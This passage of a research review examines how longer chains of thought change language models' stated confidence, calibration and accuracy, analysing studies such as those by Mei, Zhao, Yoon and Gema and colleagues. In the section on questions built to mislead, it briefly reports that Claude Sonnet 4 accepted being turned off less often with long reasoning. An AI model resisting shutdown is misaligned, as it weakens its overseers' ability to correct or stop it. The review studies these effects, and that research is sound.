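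That doesn't follow, because an ideal reasoner would show the same pattern. In the earlier example, a reasoner gives "yes" a probability of 70% and, after an hour of thought, moves to 95% two times in three and to 20% otherwise. Out of 300 such questions, 200 end at 95%, and "yes" is wrong on 10 of those. On the other 100, the reasoner switches to "no", so none of those questions is wrong both before and after. On all ten questions that stay wrong, confidence rose from 70% to 95%, even though the reasoning was sound. Looking only at those ten leaves out the questions that thinking corrected.

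With more effort, more answers had a stated confidence of 90% to 95%, and a smaller share of those answers were right. This is a better sign of trouble, because in a well-calibrated model that share would stay between 90% and 95% however many answers fell into the group. Together with the SimpleQA result, it is reasonable evidence that extra effort made these two models more overconfident on some questions, though it doesn't show how a newer model would behave.

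### A second look at the reasoning

Mei and colleagues then had three of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude) reassess their confidence in their own answers. In a fresh session, each model received the question with its original answer and reasoning, and gave a new confidence figure but could not change the answer. The researchers used three prompts: a neutral request to think about the reasoning, an instruction to identify flaws, and the same instruction with the first confidence figure hidden.

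The neutral prompt made average ECE slightly worse on the three harder question sets. The two flaw-finding prompts improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. These averages combine opposite effects, since the second look helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

o3-mini and Claude both got a chemistry question wrong, but their confidence changed differently. o3-mini first gave its answer 95%. It repeated that figure under the neutral prompt, dropped to 75% when told to find flaws, and gave 80% when it couldn't see the first figure. Claude started at 90% and rose to 95% under all three prompts, reporting no significant flaws.

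o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 may have improved without finding their mistakes, because any instruction that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence will reduce ECE, even if it lowers confidence equally for right and wrong answers. AUROC would have distinguished a uniform reduction from one concentrated on wrong answers, but the researchers measured only calibration. The most critical prompt also made calibration slightly worse on StrategyQA, where most answers were right, as a uniform reduction would. Because OpenAI hides o3-mini's raw chain of thought, the second look at its work could examine only the account of its reasoning that the model wrote in its reply.

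### Confirmation bias in long recall

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks, has been suggested as a reason why confidence might rise when accuracy doesn't. Zhao and colleagues report signs of it in an experiment where 14 reasoning models answered factual questions from memory. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They didn't ask for a confidence figure, so the experiment measures how willing a model is to answer.

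On SimpleQA, the models wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, but their accuracy did not consistently improve. The share of questions they got wrong rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

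Other models went the opposite way. Higher effort lowered Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers by 4.4 percentage points, and "I don't know" replaced 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning can also help a great deal. At its minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens, GPT-5 got 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions right and 24.5% wrong. At low effort, it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong.

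Zhao and colleagues base the idea of confirmation bias on the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model was asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI society AAAI. At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004 before arriving at 2005, then kept returning to 2005. It "recalled" a CV and a list of fellows on the society's website, neither of which it could consult, and ended up "fairly sure". The right answer is 1993, but the model had also written that the fellowships began in 2001, which would rule out that year.

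The mechanism is plausible because a later step in the chain can treat an invented memory of seeing 2005 on a list as evidence. But a few examples can't show how often this happens or whether the invented memories cause the rise in confidence. A direct way to test causation would be to delete those memories from the chain and check whether the model still answers.

The researchers also measured how far into the chain the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but it is earlier only as a share of the chain. If a low-effort chain has 100 tokens and a high-effort one has 800, the answer first appears at about token 46 in the first and token 138 in the second. At high effort, the model probably took longer to come up with its wrong answer and then spent much longer going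 over it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows another way extra tokens can turn "I don't know" into a wrong answer. When asked the amount of a 2006 bail bond, it declined to answer with a budget of 256 tokens, which ran out before it finished reasoning. With 512 tokens it finished, cited news coverage it could not check, and answered $2 million, while the reference answer is $3,000. In such cases the smaller budget prevents an error by cutting the model off, so the abstention is not a sign of better judgement.

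### What reasoning can't supply

Flat accuracy on these questions is easier to explain than rising confidence. If a model holds no information about an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, it can't produce that information by computing for longer. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a bound for questions with m equally likely answers:

P(no right answer) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

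Here I is the information the trained model contains about the answer, and declining to answer counts as a failure. For a birthday, m is 365. With I = 0, the model must fail at least 88% of the time (a plain guess would fail 99.7%). Longer chains of reasoning can't lower this bound, because I depends only on the trained model.

A model that answers more of these questions must therefore get more of them wrong. In the birthday case, it can answer at most 12% of the questions correctly. If it answers 40% of the questions, at least 28% of all its replies are wrong, and if it answers 70%, at least 58% are.

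Zhao and colleagues report as an observation that longer reasoning makes a model answer more often; the theorem doesn't predict it. An ideal reasoner with no information about the birthday would give each date a probability of 1/365 however long it thought. A model that becomes more confident has therefore wrongly treated its own text as evidence.

Search removes the restriction, because the results can contain information the model lacks. On a set of hard research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool went from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as its reasoning compute grew, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, it wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens with no gain in accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 points. This comparison supports the point about access to information better than the climate experiment does, because it varies both reasoning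 and search.

### Hypothesis lock-in

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a more formal explanation for growing overconfidence, which it calls hypothesis lock-in. In the paper's account of reasoning, a language model first draws a hypothesis, h₀. It then writes a chain of thought in which each token depends on the question, h₀ and the text so far, and finally gives an answer and a confidence figure.

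In the proof sketch, C is the share of reasoning tokens that support the initial hypothesis, h₀. Supporting text makes further supporting text more likely, so C tends to grow as the model reasons. Stated confidence is assumed to increase with C, so it rises too. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on whether h₀ was right, which was settled before the reasoning began.

Suppose the model's first hypothesis, h₀, is right on 60 of 100 questions, and average confidence rises from 60% to 90%. If the model never abandons h₀, accuracy stays at 60% and confidence exceeds it by 30 points. If reasoning corrects 20 of the 40 wrong hypotheses, accuracy reaches 80% and the gap is 10 points. If it corrects 30, there is no gap. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the model never abandons h₀, which nothing in the proof supports.

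Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real language models can revise their hypotheses, and they call their propositions "stylized". At high effort, for instance, gpt-oss-20b dropped its first guess, 2008, and got stuck on a later one. A more realistic theoretical model would let the chance of switching guesses decline as the text gets longer. Whether overconfidence then grew would depend on how often the switches led to a right answer, which only an experiment can show.

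A smaller problem with the sketch is that a rise in the average of C doesn't guarantee a rise in average confidence without a further assumption, such as a linear relation between C and confidence.

Their own experiment doesn't support the theory either. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without reasoning training. They instructed it to reason by different amounts, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking its work. The table shows their results as percentages. Average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

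| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 95.4 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Light | 73.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 65.3 | 98.9 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| Heavy | 73.9 | 98.4 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Confidence was already near its maximum without reasoning, so most of the change came from rising accuracy.

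The ECE column can't be right. ECE averages the absolute gap in each group, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, but in every row it is. Hiremath and Hiremath use these figures to support their claim that calibration gets worse and then better. Also, only 574 of the 1,368 responses (42%) were usable, and they point out that a model may be more likely to give a usable answer when it is confident.

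They also cite a logic question that the model got wrong with full confidence both without reasoning and with light reasoning. These were separate runs, and the first had no chain of thought that could have committed the model to a wrong answer, so the mistake is more likely to come from what the model learned in training.

### Where newer models stand

The best current evidence comes from a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

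GPT-5's accuracy changed little with reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis lists it at 37.4% with low effort and 38.9% with medium, and Jackson and colleagues report 39% with high.

Newer models know more, but the effort setting still changes their scores only slightly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy as 66% at its second-highest effort setting, "xhigh", and 67% at the highest, "max". On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports 77%, 78% and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high, xhigh and max. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the September page, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. If it got just as many answers right at xhigh, it gave about one more wrong answer per hundred questions, but a one-point difference between rounded scores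 is too small to mean much.

The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81%. Of every 100 questions, it got about 39 right and 49 wrong, and the other 12 were partly right or unanswered.

This rate measures willingness to answer more than knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. The two models got similar shares right, but by the formula above their hallucination rates would be 99% and 33%. The lowest rate on the September page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that wasn't using reasoning.

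Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort on the newer version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis, so a reasoning model can decline to answer when it doesn't know. But a hallucination rate doesn't measure stated confidence. Two models might both put their chance of being right at 55%, and one might answer while the other declines. If a model answers more questions at high effort, its confidence may have risen, or it may now answer at lower confidence than before.

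## Confidence measured at successive points in one chain of thought

Each change to a thinking budget or effort setting produces a new chain of thought. Yoon and colleagues instead followed individual chains from beginning to end and found that reasoning models' stated confidence became more accurate along the way. This seems to contradict the budget experiments.

### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

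They first measured confidence in finished answers. They paired each of six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with an ordinary model from the same family. One pair, Qwen3, is a single model with its thinking mode on or off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and picked one of ten confidence classes for each answer. Two sets test factual recall, with trivia questions (TriviaQA) and unambiguous search-engine queries (NonambigQA). The other four contain harder multiple-choice questions.

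Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered six models on six datasets. In the other three, it had a lower AUROC. They attribute this to the multiple-choice format, because the non-reasoning models tended to give 95% confidence when their answer was among the options and 85% when it wasn't and they had to choose the closest one.

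The count should probably be a little lower. In the full results, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a worse ECE than its counterpart on one set of mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094), which makes a fourth exception. The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are also identical to three decimal places on every set. Two different models would almost never produce identical results, so one row is probably a copying error. Without the six duplicated comparisons, the reasoning models do better in 26 of 30, which is still a clear result.

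More accurate answers don't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On the search-engine queries, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its non-reasoning counterpart got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). An ECE of 0.209 is still poor.

### Eleven readings of each chain

To see how this advantage develops, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain off at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give an answer and a confidence class at each point. They tested four of the reasoning models and their counterparts on only the two factual sets, where cutting a chain short has little effect on accuracy.

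Every chain contributes to all eleven readings, so hard questions don't dominate the later readings. The drawback is that no one can tell whether a chain in progress is 40% or 80% complete. Forcing an answer at each reading also ensures that the confidence figure always means the same thing. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before thinking normally concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right.

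Calibration improved along the chain for all four reasoning models, although one model's ECE showed no reliable trend. GLM-Z1 had some of the steepest slopes. On the trivia questions, its ECE fell by about 0.016 and its AUROC rose by about 0.026 with each tenth of the chain. Its accuracy also rose by about 0.9 percentage points per tenth, or 9 points over the whole chain. Better answers may therefore explain part of the fall in ECE, but they can't easily explain the rise in AUROC from close to chance (0.5) to nearly 0.8.

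The non-reasoning models mostly showed no reliable trend, and a few got worse. On the search-engine queries, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for token probabilities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller non-reasoning model, whose ECE grew with each step on school mathematics problems. That study compares the probabilities at every step with the correctness of the final answer, whereas Yoon and colleagues scored the answer the model was forced to give at each point.

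Yoon and colleagues call the improvement steady, but they fitted a straight line to eleven averages, and that fit can't show whether progress was steady or a large early gain was followed by little change. The averages also come from the same chains, so they aren't independent, and the usual significance test may overstate the certainty of the trends.

### Changing confidence in a fixed answer

In the Cleisthenes example, the question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B first considers Solon and sets him aside because his council had 400 members. Its confidence in Cleisthenes dips while it considers Pericles and peaks near the end, after the model writes that it doesn't think it is mixing up any details.

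Because the forced answer never changes, an ideal reasoner's confidence in it should not move in a predictable direction. It can still reasonably rise or fall, for example when the reasoner recalls a relevant fact. The last rise is harder to justify, because the sentence before it adds no new fact. The fall at Pericles is also a little odd, because a reasoner that habitually considers alternatives should expect one to come up, and should lose confidence only if that alternative is stronger than expected.

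### Removing the doubts from a chain

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call slow thinking, such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. To test this, they edited finished chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, mostly using GPT-4.1, and had the model answer again from the edited text. The table gives the results on the trivia questions.

| Chain given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
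|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing exploration and backtracking from the chain of thought nearly quadrupled expected calibration error (ECE) but barely changed accuracy. On the search-engine queries, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.341, again with almost no change in accuracy. Removing the passages where the model explicitly assessed its own confidence had a much smaller effect.

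This is good evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on the doubts and alternatives in its chain. But the edited chains kept only the parts that directly supported the final answer, and anyone who sees only the case for an answer is likely to be too sure of it. The edit also removed hedges and a lot of text. In one example, it reduced five paragraphs of hesitation about which country awards the Order of the Elephant to four sentences. Removing hedges alone raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.109, more than half of the total increase, so exploration may contribute less than the last edit suggests. A control that removed the same amount of other text would show how much of the effect is due to length.

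The hedges seem to affect how high the stated confidence is more than how it ranks the answers. Without them, the model nearly always gave either 95% or 65%. Most answers at 95% were right and most at 65% were wrong, so AUROC improved even though the model had become more overconfident.

The non-reasoning models could also benefit from this style of reasoning. When the prompt included three of R1-Distill's chains as examples, GLM-4's ECE on the trivia questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its accuracy rose by less than two points.

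### Continuing past the natural end

Yoon and colleagues tested whether calibration keeps improving when a chain is extended past its original end. They used budget forcing, appending "Wait," to finished chains for several rounds. Brier scores on the search-engine queries did not reliably improve, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that the quality of slow thinking matters more than its quantity.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) got a more positive result with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They gave it 270 questions and used budget forcing to fix the length of its reasoning. Going from no reasoning to 100–500 tokens raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

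Most of this doesn't conflict with the null result. A few hundred tokens is about the length of the Cleisthenes chain, which the model wrote without any forcing, so the gain comes largely from letting it reason for a normal length. On factual questions, though, Podolak and Verma report that confidence kept getting better at separating right from wrong answers as they forced the model to reason for longer. They may have helped this along by prompting the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. They also used AUROC, which can improve when the Brier score does not.

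The model was overconfident even though its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. Its confidence averaged 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. Since 63% of its answers were right, its overall average was about 89%, which is 26 points too high.

Podolak and Verma also gave the chains to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict R1-Distill's final answer. At about 3,400 tokens, the spread of its predictions separated right from wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill's own stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85). Like the editing experiment, this suggests that much of the useful information is in the text. Podolak and Verma go further, concluding that the model has no hidden confidence to report before it reasons, but their experiment can't establish that. A model may hold such information without using it in the confidence it states.

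### How early the final answer becomes fixed

Instead of forcing an answer, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, let the model finish. They take the beginning of a chain, have the model complete it many times, and count how often it reaches the answer that the original chain reached:

stability = (1/N) × Σ 1[y⁽ⁿ⁾ = y]

Here, y is the original chain's final answer, y⁽ⁿ⁾ is the answer from the nth fresh continuation, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The sum runs over all N continuations, normally 128. If 96 of 128 continuations from the halfway point end in 204, as the original did, stability at that point is 75%.

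Bachmann and colleagues found that chains ending in a right answer were not always more stable than chains ending in a wrong one. Early in its reasoning, a model can already be almost certain to end at a particular wrong answer. The evidence is limited to curves for a few competition problems from two small non-reasoning models, with no count of how often this happens.

A rising curve isn't evidence of a fault, because the researcher picks the target answer after seeing where the chain ended. Suppose 60% of all runs on a question end in 204. After the first paragraph, half the chains have reached a point where 90% of continuations end in 204, and the other half have reached a point where 30% do. The average across all chains is still 60%. But out of every 100 chains, 45 from the first group and 15 from the second go on to end in 204, and the average stability of those 60 is 75%. Bachmann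 and colleagues prove that such a rise must occur, on average, in chains that end correctly, and the same argument works for any other ending.

For the same reason, some of the rise that *The Cost of Reasoning* reports in the final answer's token probability was to be expected, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Bachmann and colleagues also tracked the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and found that it often jumps. They divided each chain into twenty parts and looked at correct chains on problems that the model sometimes got wrong. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the share rose by more than 40 percentage points from one part to the next at least once in 36% of these chains. So a chain can still reach the correct answer after a long stretch without progress.

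### Dips at the word "Wait"

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, took readings at every token, without interrupting the chain. The study used 8,000 chains on mathematics problems from a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Token confidence is defined there as

c = −(1/20) × Σ log pⱼ

where p₁ to p₂₀ are the probabilities of the twenty likeliest next tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the other nineteen have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so c is high. If several tokens are competing, c is low.

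At words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", token confidence fell to 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average, then recovered within about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong chains, but wrong chains contained slightly more of these words, with 7.7 per thousand tokens on the easier of two problem sets, compared with 6.9 in right chains.

Token confidence measures how strongly the model predicts the next token, so it differs from stated confidence. After "7 × 8 =", a model can give "56" a probability close to 1 even if the multiplication has nothing to do with the problem. A dip at "Wait" shows that the text could continue in several ways at that point, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model has low confidence in its answer.

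Some summaries of token confidence also change with chain length alone. One popular method scores a chain by its lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. A longer chain has more such stretches, so its score tends to be lower. Mallappa found that, after adjusting for chain length, this score separated right from wrong answers no better than chance.

### Why the budget experiments point the other way

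The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Confidence in | Models | Change in reasoning | Result on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' certainty | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token cap, from zero | More overrating |
| Mei and colleagues | Own answer | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low to high effort | Higher ECE on SimpleQA |
| Yoon and colleagues | Own answer | Four open models | Share of the model's own chain, from zero | Mostly better calibration |
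| Podolak and Verma | Own answer | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imposed length, from zero | Higher AUROC |

The results of Lacombe and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured confidence about different things. A model can increasingly overrate how sure climate scientists are while getting better at judging its own answers. This difference doesn't explain the apparent conflict between Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues, who also asked models about their own answers.

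Podolak and Verma imposed the length of the reasoning, and on factual questions confidence became more informative while accuracy hardly changed. This counts against the possibility that reasoning helps when the model chooses its length and harms when someone else imposes it. Imposing a length is not enough to cause the harm, though it might contribute in other models.

Models write more about hard questions, so comparing chains whose length the model chose can mislead readers about how confidence changes within one chain. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that on difficult science questions, longer chains had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) also found lower confidence after longer chains, on tasks with several correct solutions. But a model might end at 95% after 1,000 tokens on an easy question and at 70% after 8,000 on a hard one,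 even if its confidence rose throughout both chains.

The effect of longer reasoning on confidence clearly depends on the model. For example, higher reasoning effort raised o3-mini's confidence in wrong answers more than Claude's. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimated the effect of reasoning length on confidence for a range of models and found that it was mostly close to zero and varied in direction. Training may be one reason for these differences. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model's training method affects whether its confidence is informative before, during or after the chain of thought.

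The starting point might matter just as much. Yoon and colleagues and Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, whereas Mei and colleagues compared low effort with high. The model may consider the main alternatives and correct much of its initial overconfidence in the first few hundred tokens, then add little or go over the same answer again. The null result for forced continuation fits this explanation. So does Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 improved greatly on SimpleQA between minimal and low effort but gave more wrong answers at high effort.

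The effect of the starting point can't be separated from the effect of the model, because both differ between Mei and colleagues' experiment and the other two. Outside researchers can't force answers partway through o3-mini's hidden chain, but they could with gpt-oss-20b, which has effort settings and a visible chain. They could get both kinds of measurement from that one model by asking for its confidence on the same SimpleQA questions at each effort level and at matching token counts within its high-effort chains.

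## Correct answers lost when a model keeps reasoning

Longer reasoning can change a model's answer as well as its confidence, sometimes from right to wrong. If this happened often, an early answer might deserve more trust than a late one. The most careful measurements so far suggest that lasting losses are rare, at least for small models on mathematics problems. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a consistent finding that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines, but the same measurements suggest that falling accuracy curves often come from comparing different sets of reasoning chains.

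### Right answers abandoned partway

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives a typical case. With 4,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 220 to a counting problem from the AIME competition. With 8,000 tokens, it rechecked the problem, raised a possible overcount and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 such losses and judged that the model had explicitly abandoned a correct answer in 54 of them. They selected only cases where the correct answer was lost, so the count doesn't show how often losses happen.

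In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often models lose a correct answer as they keep reasoning. They tested five models that reason about images on six sets of questions, including diagrams and geometry problems. They forced each model to answer before any reasoning and again after every line of its chain of thought. Using the answer key, they found the first point at which the forced answer was correct and tracked the answers from there. The chance of staying correct fell to about 0.2 after roughly 100 more lines.

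That figure probably describes very few chains. The average chain had only 17 lines, so one still running 100 lines after its first right answer was unusual, and the question was probably hard for the model. The loss was much smaller across all chains. On average, 66.5% of chains ended with the right answer, and another 10.1% reached it but ended with a wrong one. So 76.6% of chains reached the right answer, and about 13% of those ended wrong.

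Some of the early right answers may also have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random after each of 17 lines. It will pick the right option at least once in more than 99% of chains, but its last pick will be right in only 25%. This method would therefore count the right answer as lost in about three-quarters of chains, even though every pick was a guess.

Real forced answers don't vary as freely as that. Caldarella and colleagues also reply that models lost right answers more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though a lucky guess is less likely without options to choose from. This is a fair point, but a forced answer can also repeat whichever number the model happened to be considering, and the model may consider many in a long chain.

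The losses were larger in models that reasoned about text alone. Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 55.8% of the science questions in GPQA but had it at some point in its reasoning on 77.9%. GPQA offers four options and these reasoning chains averaged 125 lines, so the model could easily have reached the right answer by chance along the way. On AIME 2025, where a blind guess is very unlikely to be right, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%.

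The researchers also had another model classify 4,842 cases in which a correct answer was lost on the image questions. Arithmetic mistakes were not the most common type for any model on any question set. More often, the models being tested misread the image or reasoned badly. One model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, although it had explained that herring would increase.

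Many changes of answer don't last. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports about three flips per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions, each reversed within a few steps. A method that checks the answer after every line will detect many of these.

### Swings between wrong answers

A model can also move back and forth without ever having had the right answer. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models to carry out algorithms step by step, such as searching a grid of letters for a word. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of lines of code a program would execute to solve it, from a hundred to a million.

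They then had GPT-5 count "harmful oscillations" in the chains that QwQ, an open reasoning model, wrote on the easiest level. In a harmful oscillation, QwQ moved from one wrong result to another or went back to a result it had rejected, without making progress. Failed chains contained 1.03 of these on average, and successful ones 0.2.

The count doesn't show that oscillation caused the failures. Failed chains were much longer, so they had more room for it, and a model that can't find an answer may just keep retrying the same ideas. A rate per thousand tokens would have accounted for the difference in length. More reasoning also helped on these tasks. On the hardest level, GPT-5 got 27.8% right at medium effort and 33.6% at high effort.

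### Questions built to mislead

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. In other tasks, the model predicts students' grades from their habits or solves logic puzzles by working out from a list of clues who has which property.

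The researchers compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using token budgets and phrases such as "think harder", or OpenAI's effort settings. In the natural set-up, they left the length to the model, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning and 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. With Python distractions, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the mathematical distractions when the researchers controlled its effort, and it improved with more reasoning on the Python ones. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer when predicting grades, it gave less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress, which were worse predictors. Including examples of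 students with their real grades largely corrected this. On the logic puzzles, longer responses were less accurate in the natural set-up, but results in the controlled set-up were mixed.

When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason about questions with five mathematical distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. Harder questions can't explain the fall, because the comparison uses the same questions at every length rank. But a response may be long because the model was already confused, and accuracy showed no such fall when the researchers controlled the reasoning budget. The controlled result for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that reasoning itself did harm. The model would nearly always have been right if it had answered at once, but long reasoning led it to a wrong answer on 10% to 15% of the questions with mathematical distractions.

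That result shows that a capable model can abandon a correct answer to an easy question as it keeps reasoning. Gema and colleagues designed the questions to cause failures, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. They found no such decline in accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic problems.

A similar change occurred on questions that have no right answer. When asked about being turned off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the idea in 60% of responses with little reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. For o3, acceptance rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

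### Current-answer and final-answer accuracy

To find out whether further reasoning does harm, a researcher has to compare current-answer accuracy with final-answer accuracy at the same point in a chain. Current-answer accuracy is the chance that the model is right if stopped at that point, and final-answer accuracy is the chance that it is right after continuing. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* calls the first the commitment and the second the verdict.

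The model does not state how likely it is to be correct if it answers now, or how likely it is to be correct if it keeps reasoning. Researchers estimate the first probability by forcing an answer and checking it, and the second by running several continuations from the same point and counting how many end correctly.

The chance that a reasoning chain will end with the right answer isn't enough to decide whether to stop it early. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping the first chain now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points, while stopping the second would lower it by 25 points.

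Watching how final-answer accuracy changes doesn't help either, because it has the martingale property whether continuing helps or hurts. Writing another paragraph only sorts the possible continuations into groups, some more likely to end correctly and some less, so the average over the groups stays the same. In symbols, let Y be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Fₜ be everything written up to step t. Final-answer accuracy is Φₜ = E[Y | Fₜ], so

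E[Φₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = E[E[Y | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ] = E[Y | Fₜ] = Φₜ

If the model has the right answer now but will lose it in 40% of continuations, its final-answer accuracy is already 60%. That figure includes the losses, so on average it should not fall further as they occur.

Current-answer accuracy, πₜ, can drift. Each change in it is the drift, b, plus a surprise, η, that averages zero. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so π ends up equal to Y. Adding up all the changes from step t to the end therefore gives

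Y − πₜ = Σ (bₛ + ηₛ)

Averaging both sides over the possible continuations turns Y into Φₜ and removes the surprises:

Φₜ − πₜ = E[Σ bₛ | Fₜ]

The net change in accuracy expected from further reasoning is the difference between the probability that the current answer is right and the probability that the final answer will be right. For example, suppose the current answer has a 90% chance of being right, and further reasoning is expected to lower accuracy to 75% and then raise it to 80%. Stopping now would give accuracy 10 points higher than reasoning to the end, but stopping at 75% would give accuracy 5 points lower.

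These results matter for early stopping, where software ends a chain once more reasoning seems unnecessary. A probe trained to predict whether a chain will end correctly estimates only final-answer accuracy, which isn't enough to determine when to stop. Trained probes also may not behave as the theory predicts. The researchers built one probe for each probability, and changes in the final-answer probe's estimates were about as predictable as changes in the other's. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns exact probabilities, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was estimation error or information that the probe didn't receive.

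### How accuracy can fall when no answer changes

Many reports of declining accuracy plot the share of right answers among the reasoning chains still running at each length. Suppose four chains are running at 2,000 tokens and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of those three then finish. At 3,000 tokens, one right chain and one wrong chain remain, so accuracy has fallen to 50% even though no answer has changed.

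Any change in such a curve splits exactly into two parts. Let M(T) be accuracy at length T among the chains still running at T, and let T′ be a greater length. Then

M(T′) − M(T) = [change in accuracy from T to T′ in chains still running at T′] + [accuracy at T of chains still running at T′, minus accuracy at T of all chains running at T]

The first part measures changes in answers and the second measures selection. In the example, the first is zero and the second is −25 points.

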